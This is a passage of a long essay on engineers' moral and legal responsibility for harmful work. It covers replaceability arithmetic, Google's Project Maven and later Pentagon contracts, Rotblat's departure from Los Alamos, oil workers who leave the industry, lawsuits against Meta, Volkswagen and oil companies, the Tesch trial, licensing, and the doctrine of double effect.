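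Utilitarians can try to avoid the conclusion that George should take the job by counting what the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* calls remote effects, such as the chance that George might be miserable in the laboratory or set a precedent for other chemists. Williams expected this reply. He argues that if taking the job is right, a utilitarian should regard George's misery as irrational and hope he gets over it, and that a precedent matters only if other people hear about it and copy it.

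The utilitarian objection that other people suffer for George's integrity is harder to answer. If the rival finishes a nerve gas two years early, George's refusal will not help its victims. But the utilitarian case relies on George being bad at his job. He has to take a salary, perhaps for decades, for research that he hopes will go slowly, without coming to share his colleagues' views. Few people could do that. If he became a good weapons chemist, he would have given up his principles and also helped to develop the weapons.

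### Putting numbers on a refusal

Williams simply stipulates that somebody will fill George's post and that the substitute will be worse. Real jobs vary on both points. Let *p* be the chance that the post stays empty, *H* the harm the engineer would do in it, and *S* the harm a substitute would do. The harm she can expect to avoid by refusing is then

*pH* + (1 − *p*)(*H* − *S*)

The first part is the chance that the post stays empty multiplied by the harm avoided. The second is the effect of having a different person do the work, which is positive if the substitute is less capable and negative if he is more eager. For George, the post is certain to be filled (*p* = 0) and the substitute would do more harm than George would (*S* > *H*), so refusing makes things worse.

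*H* is the difference between filling the post and leaving it empty. An engineer's equal share of her project's harm, such as 27 deaths from an oil field, doesn't belong in the formula. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered reasoning from such shares a mistake in moral arithmetic. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people on your own while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Your share of the miners would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because the miners will live either way.

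Suppose a 200-million-barrel oil field would yield 1% less if a reservoir engineer's post stayed empty. That is two million barrels, or about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If rival producers made up half the shortfall, the empty post would prevent 500,000 tonnes of emissions, or 68 deaths at Bressler's central rate of one death per 7,309 tonnes. But plenty of people want the job, so the chance that it would stay empty if she refused it is perhaps 2%, and her refusal would prevent about 1.4 deaths on average. If she took the job and cared about the climate, she might persuade her managers to collect gas that another engineer would have flared, preventing 44,000 tonnes of emissions, or six deaths.

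Compare her with a chemist who is one of the few people able to keep a nerve agent stable in storage. Suppose the chemist's work would also lead to 68 deaths, the laboratory has a 30% chance of finding no replacement, and any replacement would be about a fifth less effective. These figures are invented, apart from Bressler's rate.

| Who refuses | Chance the post stays empty | Deaths if she takes it | Deaths if a substitute does | Deaths avoided by refusing |
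|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir engineer, no different from her successor | 2% | 68 | 68 | 1.4 |
| Reservoir engineer who would cut flaring | 2% | 68 | 74 | −4.5 |
| Scarce chemist | 30% | 68 | 54 | 30 |

So the oil engineer who cares most does harm by leaving, which is a problem for anyone trying to persuade conscientious people to leave the industry. But this assumes she would win the argument about flaring. If she had only a one-in-five chance, staying and leaving would have about the same expected effect.

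The formula also leaves out what the engineer does instead if she refuses, which may matter more than anything in the table. Her substitute may also leave a useful job or another harmful one to take her place. The estimate of *p* often comes from someone with an interest in it. In George's story, the man who vouches for the rival is also trying to fill the post.

Even in a crowded field, *p* is a little above zero, because an employer who loses a candidate has to pay slightly more or hire slightly fewer people. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2014 that replaceability can make it acceptable to take a controversial but lucrative job and give much of the pay to charity. A year later 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he had co-founded, said that replaceability mattered less than it had previously suggested.

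### Many small refusals

Some engineers make a different excuse, that their part is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel bad, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

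Parfit made a similar point by imagining a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of every one of a thousand victims. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

These replies work well against a developer who knows that nine other teams are also depriving teenagers of three minutes of sleep. They are much weaker in George's case, because the bandits all take beans, while George's rival has done nothing yet and the research will go on even if George declines. Glover treated "someone else will do it" as a separate excuse, and he had little patience with people who refuse only to avoid being involved themselves.

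George's refusal could still matter if enough other chemists might refuse too. Suppose a weapons project needs eight of the twelve people in the world who can do a certain job, so a fifth refusal would end it. If one of the twelve thinks every number of refusals among the others, from zero to eleven, is equally likely, she has a one-in-twelve chance that exactly four of them will refuse and hers will be decisive. If the project would kill 1,000 people, her refusal saves about 83 lives on average, though it most likely saves none. Parfit thought it was a clear mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are this high. This argument is weaker for oil, because companies can train more engineers whenever they need them, so no fixed number of refusals would stop them.

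In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American academics, including more than half the professors in the twenty leading physics departments, pledged to take no money for research on Reagan's missile shield. The government had other laboratories and contractors, and the research went on. But Congress gave the programme much less money than Reagan asked for, probably partly because the pledge showed how many experts thought the shield wouldn't work. If so, the pledge affected the programme mainly by influencing politicians rather than by leaving the government short of physicists.

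### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring artificial intelligence into military work. The armed forces had far more drone footage than their analysts could watch, and Google's part was to help analyse it. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to hide its role by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

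Google's work on the project became public in March 2018. An internal petition asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). About 4,000 employees signed and a dozen resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition. On 1 June, an executive reportedly told staff that Google would let the contract lapse when it expired in 2019.

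Six days later Google published principles for its work on AI. It promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, but said it would still help the armed forces with work such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. It also said it would consider, among other factors, whether its technology was unique or "more generally available", which applies the replaceability argument to a whole company.

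Palantir, which Karp runs, took Google's place soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the software become a permanent item in its budget.

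The refusal did not stop the military from using AI to find targets, because another company, much keener than Google, was willing to do the work. The Pentagon may have lost some months in the changeover, but nobody seems to have measured this. The petition asked Google to stay out of warfare, and it was much more successful at that. In 2018 Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract because of its new principles, as Alex Turner (2026) notes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

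The pledge lasted almost seven years. In February 2025 Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, Fortune (2025) reported. By December 2025 the Pentagon had a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini model, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In April 2026 Google agreed that the military could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says that the technology should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but according to legal experts, it does not oblige the Pentagon to comply.

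Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Google signed the deal anyway, and in October an engineer at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, resigned over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

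Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven in 2018, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened the staff. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher added that automation was shrinking the workforce. In the formula, *p* has fallen, because a company that expects to need fewer engineers has less reason to fear losing some.

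Turner, who left DeepMind over the deal, judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few people who were hard to replace might change its mind. As far as outsiders know, none of the hard-to-replace people threatened to leave, so his theory remains untested. He also quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out in 2018. A protest can evidently affect a company's reputation for years, even if it doesn't stop the next contract.

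### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared, as Szilard did, that Germany would build the bomb first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience.

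Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project made no visible difference to the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. It could hardly have encouraged others to leave, because he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. By his account, most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use the bomb, and some who shared his worries stayed because they were curious to see whether it would work or feared for their careers.

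Rotblat achieved far more after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics, and in 1955 he worked out from fallout data that an American hydrogen bomb test had been much dirtier than officials had let people believe. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately. These talks helped prepare the way for arms control treaties, including the partial test ban of 1963. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He might have done all this even if he had stayed until the end of the war. Szilard stayed, and he attended Pugwash too. But leaving early gave Rotblat a moral authority that few other physicists had.

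### Life After Oil

There is little systematic research on engineers who leave oil companies because of climate change. Marritz (2026) notes in *In London, a social group aims to help workers imagine life after oil* that no statistical agency counts them. Wallis (2026), in *As the Oil Majors Retreat on Climate Promises, Industry Insiders Are Asking*, mentions research suggesting that more than a quarter of oil and gas workers are considering leaving. But people consider leaving jobs for many reasons, and the oil industry tends to lay off staff when prices fall. Wallis is also on the core team of a group that supports people who leave.

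That group is Life After Oil, which launched in Westminster on 11 February 2026. About 50 former employees of Shell, BP, TotalEnergies and Texaco formed it, according to the Morning Star's *Ex-oil workers join forces to campaign against climate failures*. One or two dozen of them meet monthly in a London pub. The founder, Nick Smith, comes from a family that has sold coal and oil for four generations, and his own businesses still supply fuel where customers have no good alternative.

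In about 2006, Ian Haslam, a member who had worked in the industry for 25 years, was looking at maps of the sea off Greenland with colleagues at British Gas. Somebody remarked that the ice might be gone in ten or twenty years, making it easier to drill for oil. Nobody else in the room seemed to find this ironic. Haslam spent a year reading the research and decided that climate change was real and mostly man-made. Some years later the company offered him money to leave, and at his farewell party he told his colleagues that he thought what they were doing was wrong. It was brave to say so, but the company was paying people to leave, so it probably had enough staff to carry on without him.

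Jeremy Leggett, a geologist who left the industry decades ago and founded a solar company, hopes for a larger effect. He told Wallis that talent is the industry's "lifeblood" and that people should move it into clean energy. So far the industry has managed easily with fewer people. Marritz reports that it supports 40% fewer American jobs than a decade ago, partly because of better technology, and that fewer students are taking degrees in petroleum engineering. Over roughly the same period, American crude oil production has risen by about half.

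Leggett's career is a better argument for leaving than his theory, because his company became a major part of Britain's solar industry. Jo Alexander, who advises Life After Oil, comes close to admitting this in *Leavers' party* (2026). She describes how people inside oil companies tell themselves that they are small cogs, that someone else would replace them, and that the job might as well go to someone who cares about the planet. She thinks they can do good through whatever work they choose next, but she does not claim that the company will change when they leave.

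### Leaving or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in a failing organisation can leave or complain. Managers listen more to complaints from people who might otherwise leave, but if the people who care most leave first, hardly anyone is left to complain. Google employees combined the two well in 2018. A dozen resigned, which showed that the threat of leaving was real, and nearly 4,000 signatories were still at the company and could also leave.

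Staying without a threat of that kind has a mixed record. Szilard stayed with the bomb project to argue about its use, and the government ignored him. Facebook's data scientists stayed and kept writing memos, and the company adopted part of what they wanted, nearly three years late.

Alexander tried both leaving and working from the inside. She spent almost 11 years at BP, on work that included mapping the seabed off Libya, and then left to become a climate activist. In 2020 a new chief executive set out to cut BP's oil and gas production, and after meeting him she went back. Colleagues told her they liked the way she thought but weren't ready for it yet. In 2023 BP retreated from its targets and she left again. She now thinks investors' demand for short-term profit is too strong for anyone inside to resist, at least at the moment. That seems right about BP in 2023, though its change of direction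 in 2020 makes it hard to say that insiders never have a chance. Five current and 19 former Shell employees are trying a route between leaving and staying, and have used their shares to put a resolution to the company's shareholders.

Turner offers a useful test for people who say they stay to have influence, which is whether that influence produces something when it matters most. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has made this argument for staying inside Google, but Turner points out that the 2026 contract put no binding limits on the military. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and outsiders could not know. But without such a test, people who stay for influence can always tell themselves it will come later.

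An engineer who wants her company to stop flaring gas can apply the test fairly easily. Her aim is definite, her managers could grant it at a modest cost, and she would know within a year or two if she had failed. Someone who stays at an oil company hoping to turn it away from oil would find the test much harder to apply, and would probably do more good in geothermal energy. A specialist who is hard to replace can also tell her employer in advance what would make her leave.

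Leaving is also much easier for some people than for others. Haslam left with a payment from his employer after more than 25 years in the industry. George had poor health, small children and no other offer. Even someone who thinks George should have turned down the laboratory job could not blame him much for taking it.

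## Whom courts and professional bodies have held responsible

Almost all court cases over harm from social media and oil have been against companies. Parents sue Meta and cities sue ExxonMobil, while engineers appear as witnesses, if at all. In other fields, a few engineers have lost their licences and a few have gone to prison, usually for lying rather than for the harm itself.

### Why companies are the defendants

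In English and American law, vicarious liability lets the victim of a careless engineer sue her employer, and the victim can usually sue the engineer as well. Few victims sue the engineer, because Meta could easily pay a $6 million award that would bankrupt most developers. Even if the engineer is sued, her employer may end up paying, since California, where Meta has its headquarters, requires companies to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Strict liability for defective products applies to businesses that make or sell them, not to their employees.

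A case against a company is also easier to prove than one against a single developer. A victim suing a developer would have to show what that developer should have known and what her own change contributed, which may be impossible if ten teams each made changes that shortened a teenager's sleep by three minutes. A victim suing the company usually has to show only that somebody there was careless, without identifying who.

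Individuals are even harder to hold responsible in criminal cases, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed eleven workers. BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter, but no individual was convicted of it. Prosecutors charged the company's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence.

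Executives have the same protection. Families suing Meta over harm to their children also sued Mark Zuckerberg personally, arguing that he had led the company in concealing the risks. In November 2024 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims, ruling that his control of the company was not enough to make him liable and that the families had to show he took part in the concealment himself.

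None of this is a finding that engineers are innocent. Courts decide only the claims brought before them, and hardly anyone has sued a developer of social media feeds.

### Verdicts and settlements over social media

The first of thousands of American lawsuits over social media addiction to reach a jury ended in March 2026 in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called KGM, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal in July,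 and Google said it would appeal too.

American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. KGM's lawyers therefore attacked the platforms' design, particularly infinite scroll and autoplay, which is closer to the engineers' work than users' posts are. During the five-week trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. The appeal may well depend on where design ends and content begins, because infinite scroll is harmful only when there is interesting content to scroll through.

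Meta says that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict can stand even if this is true, because in California a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The verdict is also compatible with studies that find small average effects, because the jury had to decide about one young woman.

One day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and had set a penalty of $375 million. By August, damages and penalties in the case had reached $942 million. Meta disputes the verdict.

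The states' case in Oakland, in which Arturo Béjar testified, never reached a verdict. On 26 August 2026, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The District of Columbia and three territories joined the deal, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*). Meta did not admit wrongdoing (News From The States). The deal still needed the court's approval when the states announced it.

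The $17 billion Meta agreed to pay is about the size of Volkswagen's American settlement over diesel emissions, and a small fraction of the more than $200 billion that states collected from tobacco companies under their 1998 deal, according to Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal, pushing new industry standards* (2026). Each year's payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

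The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Teenagers would generally be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and six. Meta would stop push notifications during school hours and limit displays of "like" counts, and an independent auditor would check whether the measures work. Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount. That clause protects Meta's business, but it also addresses the problem that teenagers can open another app when only one company sets limits.

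The settlement gave the states enforceable rules, but nobody had to account for their decisions. Zuckerberg had been due to testify, and the jury would have heard more about who decided what.

By early November, no second addiction case against the platforms had reached a verdict. The next two teenagers with trial dates settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). In a second Los Angeles trial, two girls said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. Meta settled with one days before the trial and with the other after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.

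Meta's largest penalty came in a separate case in New Mexico. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had broken consumer protection law more than 43 million times by misleading people about how Facebook handled their data. The next month Judge Francis Mathew ordered it to pay $25 billion, a little under $600 per violation (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The judge wrote that the deception was intentional and that executives had consistently misled users. The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

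That judgment is more than 4,000 times the award to KGM. The cases are very different, and one covers a whole state, but punishing a false statement millions of times is much easier than proving that an app made one person ill.

### Suits against oil companies

Climate lawsuits also tend to focus on deception. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018 over the rising costs of heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. The city and county say the companies knowingly sold fuel that changes the climate while concealing or misrepresenting the danger. Dozens of American states and local governments have brought similar cases, and as of September 2026 none had gone to trial, according to Legal Planet, a blog by environmental lawyers.

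Plaintiffs have good reason to avoid suing over emissions alone. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced nuisance claims about greenhouse gases under federal common law, which is made by federal judges. The Court left open whether people could bring such claims under state law, and most current cases rely on state law.

In May 2025, Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let Boulder's case go ahead. The oil companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard argument on 5 October 2026. They argue that only federal law can govern emissions that cross state borders. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Boulder's lawyer told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, but Justice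 Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution between states.

By early December 2026 the court had not ruled. It could end dozens of cases by deciding that federal law excludes them. The law professor Alejandro Camacho told Legal Planet that it could also stop Colorado from applying its law to emitters outside the state but let the deception claims continue. Or the justices could find that they have no power to hear the case yet because Colorado's courts have not reached a final judgment, and Boulder's case would then continue.

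A judge in Washington state has refused to dismiss a suit against Exxon, Chevron and others by the family of Juliana Leon, who died in the 2021 heatwave, according to Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*. Her family will probably need attribution science, which gives only a very wide range for how much climate change raised the odds of that heatwave. Another judge in the state has set a February 2028 trial for two Native American tribes' climate claims against oil companies, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

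In May 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, rejected a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who wanted the energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake. The judges thought a flood was too unlikely to reach his house, but they accepted that a large emitter could be liable for distant harm in proportion to its emissions.

No engineer seems to be a defendant in any of these cases. *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, a list of American cases from the campaign group Center for Climate Integrity, lists oil companies and their trade association as the main defendants, with a catch-all category for the rest. The environmental law charity ClientEarth probably came closest to suing individuals when it brought a case against Shell's directors over a climate strategy that it thought was bad for the company. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to let that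 case proceed, leaving it to the directors to balance the company's interests.

If the wrong is deception, this is roughly what one would expect, because planning wells deceives nobody. Engineers are easier to prosecute when they take part in the deception, as some at Volkswagen did.

### Volkswagen's engineers

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was on a test stand from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

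James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer in California, helped to develop the software that the company's diesel cars used to cheat American emissions tests. He admitted that he and his colleagues had realised in about 2006 that they could not design an engine that met the American limits and still appealed to customers. In 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison, longer than prosecutors had asked for, although he had cooperated and his lawyer blamed misplaced loyalty to his employer. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, got seven years for helping to mislead regulators once they had become suspicious.

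Both men pleaded guilty, so neither case went to trial, but the regional court in Braunschweig, Germany, had to weigh what engineers knew. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, it convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. All four could appeal.

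Fraud requires intent under German law, so prosecutors had to show that each defendant meant customers to be deceived for the company's gain, or at least saw that this was likely and accepted it. The second, weaker kind of intent can cover people who deliberately avoided asking. In 2023 Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, admitted before a court in Munich that after the emissions scandal broke he had thought some Audis might contain software that cheated the tests, and had let dealers keep selling them. The court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months, although he had not designed or ordered the software.

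All these people were guilty of deceiving customers or regulators, but none was convicted of harming anyone's health. Guillaume Chossière and his colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess pollution from cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe. Nobody could tell which deaths those were, so prosecutors could not identify a victim, as they would need to do to charge someone with causing a death. For fraud, they could identify a buyer, a price and a false statement. An engineer whose honest and lawful product killed as many people would not have faced criminal charges.

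Courts also convicted Volkswagen's mid-level employees more readily than its top executives. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until 2015, denied wrongdoing, and his trial began in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health. Liang was probably less to blame than whoever made it clear that failure was unacceptable, but he had signed the work.

### What Bruno Tesch knew

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest control firm that supplied the cyanide gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz and other camps. Bruno Tesch, a chemist, owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn was the firm's gassing technician.

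Zyklon B was a commercial product for killing lice and other vermin, and a crowded camp had much use for it, so supplying the gas was not in itself a crime. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said the court had to be sure that the Germans had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

The only serious dispute was whether the accused knew that the Zyklon B they supplied was being used to kill people. Tesch said he had known nothing. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper at Tesch's firm, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army officers. According to the report, the officers had complained that burying Jews they had shot was unhygienic, and Tesch had proposed gassing people in closed rooms, as his firm did with vermin. Sehm said he had made notes but burned them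 on a friend's advice. Two of the firm's secretaries also remembered Tesch writing or speaking about using the gas on people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them in May 1946.

The court acquitted Drosihn, the only one of the three defendants whose job was purely technical. The judge advocate said there was no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz, and that unless he was in a position to do so, he could not be guilty, however much he knew. This applied the choice condition for blame in a murder trial. The same reasoning would excuse quite a few junior engineers today, but not an engineer who designed the product supplied.

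The Soviet authorities were harsher towards engineers. In 1948 they sentenced three men from Topf & Sons, which had built the ovens and the gas chamber ventilation at Auschwitz, to 25 years in labour camps. One of them, Kurt Prüfer, had visited the site repeatedly and knew what it was for. But the Soviet system did not offer a fair trial, so these sentences are weak precedents.

The verdicts in one Dutch case depended on exactly what a chemical supplier knew. Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq thousands of tonnes of chemicals that were used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what the chemicals were for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove he knew the regime meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

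The 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court requires prosecutors to prove even more. For most crimes, it covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" them, so knowledge alone may not be enough. Under any of these rules, an engineer who designs guidance for a lawful missile and later learns that officers fired it at a school has committed no crime.

### Licences

Unlike courts, professional bodies can act without proving intent. In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, long rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter sets of rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers' firm approved the drawings, though nobody there had calculated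 whether the connections would hold.

Prosecutors found no crime to charge, but Missouri's licensing authorities found the two responsible engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, guilty of gross negligence and revoked their licences. Gillum had not checked the connection himself, but his seal was on the drawings, and the authorities held that he could not delegate the responsibility that went with it.

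An engineer's seal is a simple answer to the problem of many hands because it identifies in advance one person who answers for the design, whoever did the calculations. To get a licence and a seal, an American engineer normally needs an accredited degree, four years' experience and passes in two examinations. State boards can revoke the licence, and an engineer without one cannot sign plans that the law requires a licensed engineer to approve.

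Most engineers never need a licence. American licensing developed around bridges, buildings and other works sold to a public that cannot check them. Most states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products, on the reasoning that the company would answer for those products. This leaves the courts to decide who is responsible for harm. By the usual estimates, only about a fifth of American engineers hold a licence. Volkswagen's engine designers did not need one in Germany either, so they had no licence that could be revoked.

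Software engineers are even less subject to professional licensing. American licensing bodies introduced an examination for them in 2013 and scrapped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. In 2023 a court in Alberta refused to stop a company's unlicensed developers from calling themselves software engineers, and the province then changed its law to allow it. The developer of a social media feed therefore has no engineering licence for a board to revoke. Requiring one would be difficult because a feed changes every week and there is no standard for a safe one. A state could more plausibly ask for one named engineer to sign off on the features aimed at children.

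### What the codes leave out

When an engineer has no licence to lose, a professional society can do little more than expel her, and she keeps her job. The societies' codes also contain little they can enforce on climate or weapons. The electrical, civil and mechanical engineers' codes now mention sustainable development, but none addresses whether a member may plan an oil field. An engineer can satisfy the wording by designing a field with less flaring.

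The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code comes closest to a rule on weapons. If a system is meant to do harm, those responsible for it must make sure that the harm is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. The code therefore permits weapons in principle and leaves each member to decide between Forge's and Fichtelberg's positions.

Codes may be vague partly because of who pays for the societies. *Irresponsible Science?*, a 2019 report by the British campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, found that leading engineering institutions took money from oil and arms companies through sponsorship, corporate membership and support for school programmes, and that many published too little for outsiders to work out the amounts. The ties have not obviously weakened since. In 2023 BP handed its annual review of energy statistics to the Energy Institute, a professional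 body that registers chartered engineers and has oil companies among its corporate members.

The group opposes both industries, and the funding does not show that anyone softened a code to please a sponsor. An institution full of petroleum engineers would be unlikely to condemn petroleum even if it took no money from oil companies. The funding matters more when an engineer refuses work on a new oil or gas field or a new missile and asks her institution to back her, because its staff would then have to criticise a company that pays for their events.

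## Does it matter that weapons are meant to harm?

Engineering codes are much clearer about honesty than about which industries an engineer may work for. Darshan Karwat, an engineer at Arizona State University, criticises this in *Creating a New Moral Imagination for Engineering* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). He points out that engineers in Texas work out how to reach oil and gas in ever more difficult places while engineers in Florida prepare cities for rising seas. He also notes that some engineers refine assault weapons while others devise instruments for treating gunshot wounds, and that some design addictive apps while others design apps that help people use them less.

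Karwat acknowledges the usual defence of each industry: fossil fuels create immense value, nobody has to use social media, and countries need armed forces for stability. If these defences worked equally well, the most obvious remaining difference would be that only weapons are meant to harm people.

### The usual defences

A reservoir engineer only chooses whether to help develop one more oil field. Without that field, people would mostly give up the uses of oil they cared about least, so the immense value of oil as a whole is a poor guide to the value of her field.

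The argument for armed forces has the same gap. It justifies having some weapons, but not making every weapon or selling to every customer. Ukraine would probably have lost its independence in 2022 without anti-tank missiles and artillery, so it is hard to argue that nobody should make them. Costa Rica has managed without an army since 1948, but its neighbours are less dangerous than Ukraine's.

The claim that social media use is voluntary is weaker than it sounds. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many of them apparently used TikTok mainly because the others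 did. This defence also doesn't cover harm to people from what others do on a platform, such as a Rohingya farmer who had never opened Facebook but could still suffer because of what his neighbours read there.

### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers who think it matters whether harm is intended often appeal to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

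In its traditional form, the doctrine of double effect allows someone to cause a serious harm if four conditions hold. The act itself must be good or at least neutral. The person must not want the harm, and must avoid it if she can achieve the good without it. The harm must not be the means of achieving the good. And the good must be important enough to make up for the harm. Many philosophers add a duty to minimise the harm. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

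The standard example of the doctrine of double effect involves two bomber pilots whose bombs kill the same number of civilians. One kills them to frighten the enemy into surrender, and the other hits an arms factory knowing that people living nearby will die. The doctrine condemns the first pilot but may permit the second's attack. *Responsibility in world business* (Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, 2004) includes a real case from Norway in the Second World War. Saboteurs sank a ferry to stop the Germans moving heavy water, which they could have used in nuclear research. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian civilians. The saboteurs could not warn the passengers without alerting the Germans, but the deaths did nothing to help the plan.

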